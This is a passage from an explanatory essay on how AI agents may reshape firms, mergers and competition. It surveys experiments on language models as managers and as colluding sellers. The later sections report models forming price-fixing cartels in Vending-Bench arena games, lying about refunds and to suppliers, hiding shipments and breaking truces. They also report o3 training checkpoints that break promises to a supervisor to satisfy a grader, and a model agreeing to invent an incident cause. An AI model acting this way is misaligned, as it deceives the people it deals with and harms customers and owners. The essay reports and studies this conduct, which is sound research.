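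Mahroum argues that AI agents can now write reliable agreements and that software can enforce them automatically, so companies need fewer managers to settle disputes. With such enforcement, the customer in the earlier example would have to pay 80, and the merger would be unnecessary. He expects many people to become "agent bosses", Microsoft executive Jared Spataro's term for people who build and manage AI agents. In one of his examples, three specialists on different continents work with their agents on a climate problem for a month, then move on to other projects.

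The argument is weakest when something happens that the contract does not cover. If the customer later needs a different part, the two sides have to renegotiate, and the supplier still owns a specialised machine. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect contracts between AI agents to remain incomplete, partly because the agents will create more situations to plan for.

Mahroum himself thinks large companies will almost certainly use AI to strengthen their existing advantages, although they may come to resemble holding companies for loosely connected networks. He also accepts that traditional hierarchies may suit heavily regulated industries and projects that tie up capital for a long time. *The Headless Firm* (2026) forecasts a "Great Unbundling" into small specialists, but only in fields where knowledge changes quickly, and it also works out when control would become centralised again.

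AI would leave some other motives largely untouched, such as paying with overpriced shares or shutting down a future competitor.

### Which costs would fall faster

Coase's rule shows why theorists can agree that AI will make coordination cheaper and still disagree about the size of firms. Suppose a task costs 12 to organise inside a company and 15 to buy from another, so the company does it internally. If AI lowers the internal cost to 6 and the cost of buying to 3, the company will buy instead. If AI lowers the internal cost to 3 and the cost of buying to 6, the company will keep doing the work itself. Both costs fall by at least half in each case, but the company's choice depends only on which is lower.

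The savings from a central hub don't clearly favor larger firms either. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig calculate that *n* units dealing directly with each other need *n*(*n* − 1) links, while a hub needs only *n*. For 100 units, that is 9,900 links without a hub and 100 with one. The hub can be a headquarters that owns all the units, but it can also be a shared technical standard that lets independent companies' AI agents deal with each other. *The Headless Firm* predicts that companies providing a thin layer of such coordination will become more prominent, along with the small specialists.

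Ownership has a clear advantage over a shared standard when events keep falling outside contracts, because an owner can reassign people and machines without negotiating. Independent companies do better when a contract can describe the work fully and anyone can check the result. Much also depends on whether companies can buy the data and AI systems they need on equal terms. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of markets in which AI agents search, negotiate and buy for people, also stresses whether agents work across platforms or only within one. If each large platform admitted only its own agents, small companies would find it harder to bypass the platforms.

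Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect centralisation in the long run but note that local decisions may be better during turbulence and rapid innovation. The spread of AI could bring both, so many small firms might appear before large ones absorb or outcompete them.

Nobody has yet measured these costs in companies run entirely by AI agents. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs treat the future structure of firms as an open question and propose research to answer it.

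### When merger rules would apply

AI could also lead to more firms and larger firms at the same time. Suppose 1,000 equal firms share a market. AI then makes it so easy to start a business that 5,000 tiny firms appear and take 10% of sales, while ten large firms divide the other 90% equally. The market has about five times as many firms as before, but the HHI has risen from 10 to about 810. A firm's size also depends on whether one measures sales or staff. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that companies with heavy spending on information technology have grown more in sales than in staff, and a company run by AI agents could have enormous sales and almost no employees.

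American merger rules measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms have an HHI of 10 × 10² = 1,000. If two of them merge, the HHI rises by 200 to 20² + 8 × 10² = 1,200. If the other eight also merge in pairs, five equal firms remain, with an HHI of 5 × 20² = 2,000.

The FTC and DOJ presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market, according to Cravath's *Merger Guidelines Issued by FTC and DOJ*. The companies can try to rebut this presumption. The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982, as the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* explains. The agencies raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. In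 a memo titled *Merger Guidelines*, Ferguson (2025) told FTC staff that the FTC will use the 2023 guidelines until the agencies adopt a revision.

Each of the five mergers in this example adds 200 to the HHI, but only the fifth, which raises it from 1,800 to 2,000, would be presumptively illegal. The fourth leaves the HHI at exactly 1,800, and the presumption applies only above that level. Under the 2010 thresholds, none of the five would have been presumptively illegal, although the later ones might have attracted scrutiny.

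If five of the ten firms instead doubled their sales by running more copies of their AI workers, and the other five went out of business, the market would reach the same HHI of 2,000, but the authorities would have no merger to review.

The measure also misses the broad conglomerates in Chen and colleagues' model. If an economy had 100 separate markets with ten equal firms in each, and ten conglomerates each bought one firm in every market, the number of firms would fall from 1,000 to ten. The HHI in every market would still be 1,000, because no company would have bought a direct competitor. This guideline would therefore not apply, though the authorities have ten others that might. Customers in each market could still choose among ten sellers, but the conglomerates' owners might have much more political influence than the owners of 1,000 separate firms.

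### Rivals that use the same model

AI could make companies behave alike even if none of them merged. Ten competitors with separate owners might all choose the same AI model to run them because it was the best available or because it worked well with their suppliers' agents. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents of the same type may collaborate better with each other, in which case every company that adopted the model would give others a reason to do the same.

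Companies that use the same model are likely to share its errors. Suppose ten equal firms each forecast demand to decide how much to produce, and a typical forecast is wrong by 10%. If the errors are independent, many cancel out, and total output is typically wrong by about 3%. If all ten firms use the same forecast, the total is typically wrong by the full 10%. Hadfield and Koh compare this danger with the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

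A shared model would also change the winner's curse. In the earlier example, the highest of five independent estimates averaged 111.6 for a target worth 100. If all five bidders got the same estimate from one model, that estimate would average 100. But companies choose their targets, and they would tend to bid for those that the model overrated. All five would make the same mistake about each one, so a single error could set off a wave of bad mergers across an industry.

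Companies that share a model might also find it easier to keep prices high. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of "backdoor" collusion, in which a developer sells agents that are good at sustaining high prices, so its customers don't need to make an agreement with each other. Experiments have begun to test how readily AI agents collude.

*Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of automated companies, describes concentration in both company size and management software. The largest companies have the most data on successful management, which helps them start new businesses and grow into "mega-corporations". Regulators break up many of them, more willingly than in the past because automated companies usually lose less efficiency when split. In some countries, most companies still end up with the same management software. Governments elsewhere support a variety of systems because they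 fear that one fault could affect everyone.

Breaking up companies would do little to reduce reliance on a shared model, since the new companies could keep using it. Different instructions, private data and further training could make their agents less alike, but the agents might still share the underlying model's faults.

Calculating the HHI by model as well as by owner can help show the problem. If six of ten equally sized firms use one model and four use another, the HHI is 1,000 by owner and 60² + 40² = 5,200 by model. The higher figure exaggerates the loss of competition, because the ten firms still have different owners who want to win customers from each other. But it is a better guide to how much of the market could make the same mistake at the same time.

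## Experiments on how AI models make strategic decisions

Since 2025, researchers have put language models in charge of fictional companies and recorded their decisions. These experiments offer the first direct evidence on whether AI managers would lack the overconfidence and appetite for growth that lead some human executives into bad mergers. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and are much less capable than those available in late 2026, so newer models may show neither the faults nor the restraint described here.

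### A chief executive with a merger offer

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) asked five models to play the head of a technology company that could merge with a competitor. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Payne was testing prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based on their finding that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. According to this theory, an executive whose company is shrinking might gamble on a deal they would refuse in better times.

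The models had three choices. Accepting the merger terms would bring a guaranteed 0.5 points of market share. A counter-offer had a 50% chance of bringing 1 point, and demanding much better terms had a 25% chance of bringing 2. Each option was worth 0.5 points on average. In half the runs, Payne described the merger as an opportunity to grow. In the other half, the company was losing customers to rivals, and the same options would prevent losses instead of bringing gains.

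The description barely changed the overall result. The models accepted the terms in 82 of 125 runs (65.6%) when the company was described as losing ground and in 78 of 125 (62.4%) when it was described as having an opportunity. In the rest they made a counter-offer, and they never demanded much better terms. But GPT-4o and the reasoning version of Claude were significantly more cautious when the company was losing ground, which is the reverse of the human pattern. The other three models were slightly less cautious in that case.

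The same models took far more risk as coaches in a championship game, choosing the riskiest play 85.6% of the time when their team was behind but only 0.8% of the time when the score was tied. Payne suggests that business language makes the models cautious because they have learned to associate it with prudence and duties to shareholders.

This caution is weak evidence that an AI manager would avoid bad mergers. The safest option was to accept the merger immediately, and the models could not turn it down. Payne also had no human participants to compare with the models. The experiment shows that the models avoided gambling over the terms of a deal, but it could not detect empire building.

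### Investing in growth

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, used a business-school game to test how models balance present profits against growth. The player runs a battery company for eight simulated years and divides its research budget between an established product, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new technology. Neglecting the new technology leaves the company with a declining business, but spending too much on it too early uses up the profits that pay for the research. The player can also be fired for heavy losses.

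Allen and McDonald ran the game with 34 models dating from 2022 to late 2025 and compared their results with those of 249 business-school students on their first attempts. They changed the names of the company and its products because several models could explain how to win when asked about the game by name. The final score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue, and revenue from the new technology in the last year.

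Several models from early 2025 beat the students' average, led by OpenAI's o3-mini. Newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, did worse than the students, mainly because they tended to invest in the established business at the expense of the new one. In one run, GPT-5 decided to stop all research on the new technology, citing "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements".

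These models favoured growth less than the students did, but their restraint would not necessarily have served the owners. Expanding a declining business, as the oil companies did in Jensen's account, is wasteful, but a company can also decline because it never pays for a replacement for that business. The instructions did not tell the models what to maximise, and two of the three parts of the score rewarded sales, so the newer models' low scores may partly reflect a different view of the goal. The students also had an advantage because their course covered this dilemma.

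How much the models pursued growth also depended on their instructions. When Allen and McDonald told them to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly. The o3-mini model, which had balanced the two businesses well, spent so heavily on the new one that it lost its job in the game much earlier. An owner who told an AI manager to pursue growth could get the same result.

*Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) tested planning over a longer period, using a game by the company Skyfall AI. Six language models ran a simulated park, choosing rides, shops, staff and research to make the park as valuable as possible. The best model, GPT-5, reached 8.8% of the top human scores in a 50-day game and 4.4% in a 100-day game that required more planning. These figures exaggerate the human advantage, because the human players could retry as often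 as they liked and share strategies, while the models had only the manual and a record of their last five moves.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro waited in more than 40% of their turns in the longer game, while GPT-5 waited in fewer than 3%. In 14 games, models other than GPT-5 researched an advanced roller coaster, but in 13 of those games they never built it. This was more likely poor planning than the vanity it might suggest in a human manager, since the ride was far too expensive for the parks they had built.

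*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly whether models act too boldly or too cautiously. In its test, a model plays a chief executive who moves money between business units after considering conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. The study used 13 scenarios to test five models: Gemma-4-27B, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen-Plus, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Nemotron-9B. All were small or dated by the time it appeared in June 2026.

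The models were good at producing plans that broke no rules, scoring between 79 and 93. Each model scored lowest, between 58 and 70, on boldness, which measured whether the amount of money it moved suited the company's situation. Two common failures were falling back on a conservative plan when the situation was unclear and following a single adviser. An AI manager that followed a single adviser during a merger could serve that adviser's interests, for example those of a banker whose fee depends on the deal closing.

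Dai and colleagues ran each model only once per scenario, had no human comparison group, and decided themselves how bold a manager needed to be in each situation. Their results therefore cannot show that a human chief executive would do better.

In these games, models were more often too cautious than too eager to expand. But this caution varied between models, and changing a few words in the instructions could remove it.

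### Confidence in their own answers

An AI manager that is cautious with money could still show hubris if it is overconfident in its own estimates. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested five older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2. The models answered yes-or-no reasoning questions, generated for the study, that they were unlikely to have seen in training, and gave the probability that each answer was right. People recruited online answered some of the same questions.

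The people were right 66% of the time and expected to be right 70% of the time. All five models were much more overconfident. The best, o1, overestimated its accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and GPT-3.5 by about 60.

The difference was greatest when the models were less sure. People who were completely certain of an answer were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. But for each 10-point drop in confidence, accuracy fell by about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1, compared with about 5 points for people. At that rate, a model that is right 85% of the time when certain would be right only about 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

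Such overconfidence would be a serious fault in a manager who values companies, because those estimates are always uncertain. However, answering a quiz is different from valuing a company, and all five models are now well out of date. The experiment shows that a model can be badly overconfident without any pride or career to protect, but it doesn't show that current models are.

### Advising an ambitious executive

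Many executives will use AI as an adviser before they let it make any decisions. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers after seeing a model's answer. People's accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose more. Their overconfidence roughly doubled from about 4 points, and it nearly tripled among those who also saw how confident the model was.

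These changes came from people who had been unsure of their answers. Those with above-average confidence became neither more accurate nor less overconfident. If executives behave similarly, the ones most confident in a deal will be the hardest for an AI adviser to influence.

The adviser would also have to be willing to object. Language models often show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users instead of correcting them. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet three flawed instructions from management:

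- A product meant to relieve loneliness around the world had to achieve "broad market adoption", defined as 100 users in its first month.
- A company had to move half its customers from bottles to tubes without losing any bottle sales.
- A manager had to invent the cause of an incident in order to meet a customer's deadline.

Claude objected clearly to the dishonest instruction, the absurd definition of success and the impossible sales target. DeepSeek went along with all three, including the invented cause. GPT-5.1 and Gemini refused the dishonest instruction but accepted the absurd definition of success. Gemini objected to the impossible sales target, while GPT-5.1 noticed the problem and tried to work around it.

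An overpriced merger most resembles the first instruction, which set a target that did not serve the company's purpose, because such a merger is usually neither impossible nor dishonest. Three of the four models accepted that instruction. But this is a single example, and its target of 100 users was too modest rather than too ambitious, so a model that accepted it might still object to a reckless acquisition.

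Ozturk Birim and colleagues also found that AI advice can sound equally practical whether or not the model has the facts it needs. They gave 30 business decisions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in three versions with different amounts of ambiguity. Its answers met the stated requirements better when the researchers had cleared up all the ambiguities, scoring 4.5 out of 5 on average instead of 3.2. But its plans seemed about equally ready to carry out in all three versions. An executive who received a detailed plan for integrating an acquired company could not tell from the plan's clarity how much of it was guesswork.

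### Predicting whether a deal will close

AI models can already predict the outcome of announced mergers better than financial markets can. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which twelve AI agents study factors such as the merger agreement, the main shareholders and the likely response of regulators. A version of GPT-4o tuned on past deals then estimates the chances that the deal will close, be replaced by a higher bid, or collapse. Investors need such predictions because they can buy a target's shares below the offer price and profit if the deal closes.

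Jajal and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the deal closes and 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster would score 0.

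A forecaster who knows nothing about individual deals can still do well on the ordinary score. About 84% of the deals closed, so giving every deal an 84% chance would score 0.134. Jajal and colleagues therefore used a balanced score, which gives the good outcomes as a group the same weight as the bad ones. The same forecast would score 0.366 on that measure.

Researchers tested the system on 404 large deals in 42 countries, announced from February 2025 onwards. It scored 0.151 at predicting whether the target's shareholders would get a good outcome, defined as the deal closing or a higher bid replacing it. The researchers compared its predictions with probabilities calculated from share prices. For example, if a target traded at $40 before a $50 offer and now trades at $48, investors are treating the deal as about 80% likely to succeed. These probabilities scored 0.229, or 0.199 after the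 researchers corrected them using past deals.

Tuning made a large difference. Untuned models with the same information scored between 0.201 and 0.259, including 0.214 for GPT-5.1 and 0.231 for Gemini 3 Pro. They were better than market prices at separating risky deals from safe ones, but gave less accurate probabilities.

Predicting that a merger will close is different from judging whether it is wise. AOL's purchase of Time Warner would count as a success here because it closed. The two judgments can conflict. In one example, the system's estimate of the chance of closing rose from 82% to 91% when the researchers raised the bidder's offer by 10%, but the higher price left less for the acquirer's owners. An AI manager scored on closing deals would therefore have a reason to overpay.

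Training a system to recognise wise mergers would be much harder than training one to predict whether a deal will close. Most announced deals close or collapse within a year or so, which gives researchers a clear outcome to train on. But the value a merger creates may take many years to appear, and nobody can observe how the two companies would have done apart.

### Five bidders with one model

If the five bidders for a target worth 100 all used the same model, data and instructions, they would all make the same error, so the winner would be no more mistaken than the losers. How much the winner overpaid would depend on how the target was sold.

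Suppose the shared estimate has a standard deviation of 10, like each of the independent ones, and the target's owners refuse to sell for less than 100. The model's estimate is too low half the time, so nobody buys the company, and too high by an average of 8 the rest of the time. With independent estimates, the target almost always sells, and the highest estimate is too high by about 12 on average. If bidders offer their full estimates, sharing a model leads to about half as many purchases and a smaller average overpayment.

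An open auction gives a less favourable result. With independent estimates and the owners' minimum price of 100, the winner pays about 106 on average. When bidders share an overestimate, none of them drops out before the price reaches it, so the winner pays 108 on average. Shared estimates still lead to fewer purchases, but each costs the buyer more.

When bidders share a model, their agreement is also less reassuring, because their errors no longer cancel out. Asking the same model again may not help, since fewer than 2% of answers changed each time Sun and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Allen and McDonald suggest combining several different models, because any one model may have unknown weaknesses.

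### When the score conflicts with the owner's wishes

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, an essay introducing a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, argues that AI will first take on the strategy work where its performance is easiest to measure. AI managers would then work mostly on tasks with a clear score, and the score might conflict with what their owners want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such a conflict. They used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which an automated grader scores a model's work. None had received safety training.

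The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The researchers used documents instead of telling the model directly what the grader wanted, because a capable model might recognise such a statement as a test.

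A version of the model from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training continued. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents.

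A similar habit could turn an AI manager scored on revenue into an empire builder, even if its owners had told it they wanted long-term value. It might correctly predict that an acquisition would lose them money and still make it.

The experiment did not involve mergers, and it used versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release. Safety training may weaken the habit, but Højmark and colleagues warn that it may only teach a model what graders reward in particular situations. Testing has the same limitation, because a model that tries to please its grader could turn down every bad merger in a test if it believes restraint is rewarded there, then accept one when its score depends on revenue.

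## Experiments on secret deals between AI agents

Two rivals can get much of what a merger would bring them by colluding, which means coordinating to keep prices high or to divide a market. Collusion is explicit if they communicate an agreement, and tacit if each only watches what the other does and responds. The companies stay separate either way, so collusion doesn't trigger merger review.

Researchers have let AI agents run competing sellers in simulated markets to see whether they collude. These experiments test only the kind of secrecy found in cartels, which hide their arrangements from customers and the authorities and usually make money for the companies' owners. An executive who takes a side payment may hide it from the owners themselves, and it can cost them money, so an AI agent that readily joined a cartel might still refuse a bribe.

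### How collusion holds together

Suppose two shops sell the same drink. If both charge a high price, each earns $10 a week. If one undercuts the other, it earns $15 that week and the other earns $2. If both charge the low price, each earns $6.

In any single week, a shop earns more by charging the low price. It earns $15 instead of $10 if its rival's price is high, and $6 instead of $2 if its rival's price is low. But the shops compete every week, so each can keep its price high as long as the other does, and switch permanently to the low price after any cut. A shop that undercuts then gains $5 in the first week but loses $4 in every later one, so it is worse off by the third week.

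Whether this threat works depends on patience. Let δ be what a dollar earned next week is worth to a shop today. Keeping the high price forever is worth 10/(1 − δ), while undercutting is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). The high price therefore lasts if

δ ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 6) = 5/9 ≈ 0.56.

A shop that values next week's dollar at less than 56 cents will undercut.

Slow detection makes collusion harder. If the rival takes a second week to notice the price cut, the undercutter collects $15 twice and the threshold rises to about 0.75. Extra sellers also make collusion harder. If five shops shared the same total profits, each would earn only $4 a week at the high price and $2.40 at the low one. An undercutter could still take $15, so the threshold would be about 0.87.

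A known closing date should also undermine the arrangement. Nobody can punish a price cut made in the last week, so both shops will cut then. Neither shop then has anything to lose by cutting a week earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every week back to the start. In practice, people often cooperate until close to the end.

None of this requires the shops to talk to each other or their managers to be ambitious. An AI manager working for patient owners could make the same calculation and check its rivals' prices far more often than a person would.

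### The number and kind of sellers

Early experiments used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program starts with random prices and learns by trial and error which ones earn more. Such programs can learn to keep prices high, but a company would lose money while its program was learning. Language models start with some knowledge of business. According to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), GPT-4 could collude tacitly only if it could keep notes, and weaker models struggled. Newer models that reason in writing before they act don't need notes to collude, even when they are small.

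Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how well collusion holds up when the sellers differ. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit, but not the formula that linked them. The researchers made agents patient or impatient by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period. They also checked that the agents could find the competitive and monopoly prices, and the agents came within 5% of the theoretical value for both.

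| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |

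The results mostly follow the theory. Patient pairs kept prices up and stressed the need to avoid price wars in their written reasoning. Surprisingly, three sellers raised prices further than two, although they took longer. One possible reason is that an extra competitor lowers the competitive price, so the same high price is further above it. With five sellers, collusion never became established.

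These figures suggest that a merger could do more harm in a market run by such agents than the merged company's market share indicates. If two of four patient sellers merged, the remaining three might find it much easier to keep prices high together. Keppo and colleagues recommend that merger reviews also consider whether a deal would give companies the same pricing objectives, because a patient agent and an impatient one collude less well than two patient ones.

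Q-learning programs paired with language models did not settle into stable collusion within 1,000 rounds, apparently because the simpler programs could not interpret the language models' pricing as an invitation to cooperate. Prices were still 8% above the competitive level when the Q-learning program kept learning during the game, about the same as in the pairs with unequal data. Differences in model size protected customers even less, with the larger model setting the price and the smaller one following.

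Some evidence supports the worry that rivals run by the same model would compete less. But requiring them to use "different models" is too vague a remedy, because two reasoning models of unequal ability may collude as effectively as identical ones.

Some field evidence suggests the same. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, some of which used software to set prices. According to Keppo and colleagues' summary, profit margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. If it had only helped stations predict demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. But the software was not a language model, and because owners chose when to adopt it, local conditions might explain part of the pattern.

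### Dividing a market

Rivals can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. Suppose two companies can both make chairs and tables. For each product, the price is 100 minus the total number sold, and each item costs 10 to make. If the companies compete in both markets, each makes 30 chairs and 30 tables, the price of each product is 40, and each company earns 1,800. If one makes only chairs and the other only tables, each makes 45, the price rises to 55, and each company earns 2,025.

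Each company still has half of all sales, so a measure that covered furniture as a whole would not show the change. But each now has a monopoly on one product without a merger, so the HHI for chairs and the HHI for tables both double from 5,000 to 10,000.

Lin and colleagues (2024) found that language models in a simulated market with several products could come to specialise in different products, even though nobody told them to collude and they could not message each other. The agents aimed for profit and remembered past rounds. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment and reuses its setting.

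Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then compared two remedies, using six pairings of models, three of which combined different models. They ran each arrangement 90 times. With no rules, half the runs ended in severe collusion. Adding a ban on collusion to the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement.

The other remedy was a system of automatic penalties. A public rulebook listed the standings a company could have, the evidence that would change them, the penalties that followed and the ways to recover. One program searched the market results for signs of collusion, and another applied the penalties and recorded them in a log whose entries could not be altered. The system did not directly change the agents' production decisions. Severe collusion fell to five of 90 runs (5.6%).

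Real competition authorities have a harder job than the simulated one, which saw the market's results as they happened and could act without going to court. The agents may also have learned to avoid the patterns that triggered penalties, which would be less valuable than learning to compete. Still, the large difference between the two remedies suggests that these agents responded more to consequences than to prohibitions.

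Written bans on collusion had mixed results in other experiments. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, agents using DeepSeek-R1 colluded even after the researchers told them not to. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to such instructions. An owner could not assume that a ban that worked with one model would still work after switching to another.

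### A simulated year of selling drinks

Those agents colluded without discussing it, but agents can negotiate openly in the competitive version of *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It looks for suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Its instructions say it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but each is scored separately.

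In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel. According to the fan site Claude World, it persuaded Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, also formed cartels. All three lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

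Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, fixed prices less often and showed none of the other misconduct. In one run it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed price coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It frequently threatened a price war against agents that broke an agreement, the same punishment that keeps the two shops' prices high. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics.

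In five arena games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models equally likely to form cartels would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

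Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could influence the competitor's prices. A price agreement between equals depends on trust, but a wholesaler can stop supplying anyone who disobeys. A company that controls its competitors' supplies can direct part of their business, so its owners may gain much of the power of a merger without one.

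None of this made Fable 5 a good manager, and it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

### Broken truces in July

In July, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents emailed each other under pseudonyms. They knew their rivals were AI systems but not which ones.

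Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one agreement. All three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. After the other two agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Charging a penny less was very profitable because arena customers nearly always choose the cheapest option. If three machines split 90 customers a day equally at $2.15, each makes a profit of $19.50. If one machine takes all 90 at $2.14, it makes $57.60. The gain lasts only until the other agents lower their prices, which they can do quickly.

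Opus 5 was the least reliable partner overall. It broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). At one point it identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later made similar proposals, such as dividing products among the machines.

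The contest may have encouraged betrayal. TechRepublic describes the agents' task as making more money than the other models. A cartel that enriches every member equally doesn't help anyone finish first, so an agent trying to win has an extra reason to cheat. Companies that seek only their own profit would have less reason to cheat, and their agreements might last longer.

Despite breaking truces, Opus 5 did not win the July 24 round. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over six arena runs, while Opus 5 paid $8.54.

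### No cartels in September

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the three models did not collude in the next round, which consisted of four arena games in September. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, but its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

The models made money without forming cartels. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, while Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each averaged about $8,000. All three did better than the July winner. They may just have been better at running a vending machine, so this does not prove that honest competition pays more than collusion.

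All three still deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. Grok 4.7 recorded in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

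Models sometimes misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. The statements counted as lies are therefore unlikely to be honest errors.

The same trick would work in a merger negotiation. In the earlier example, the target's owners would accept 105 and the buyer would pay up to 130. If the target's agent invents a rival bid of 120, the buyer may raise its offer to 121. Keeping the limit of 105 secret is normal bargaining, but making up a bidder deceives the buyer and could expose the target to a lawsuit.

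Results since February do not show steady progress. Opus 4.8 colluded less than the models before it, Fable 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8, Opus 5 colluded in every game, and Opus 5.5 colluded in none. OpenAI's models became less honest, since GPT-6 Astra never lied in its runs but the later GPT-6 Sol did. A company that upgraded its AI manager could therefore see very different behavior toward cartels or suppliers, even with the same instructions.

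The September games appear to be the latest in the arena. Andon Labs has since launched *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI systems devise their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world.

### Simulated markets and real owners

One objection to these games is that the instructions encourage the behaviour observed, because they tell the model to maximise its bank balance and that nothing else counts. Real owners also care about their reputation and about staying within the law, and could tell an agent so. But many companies set their managers narrow financial targets, and the experiments with written bans suggest that some models will put the target ahead of the ban.

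The vending simulation also had very weak enforcement. In July the agents could report misconduct to management, but every report received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened, so an agent had little reason to expect punishment. Severe collusion became rare in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, where agents faced real penalties within the game. A company or government that wants to prevent cartels between AI agents probably has to make a penalty likely enough to change the agents' behavior.

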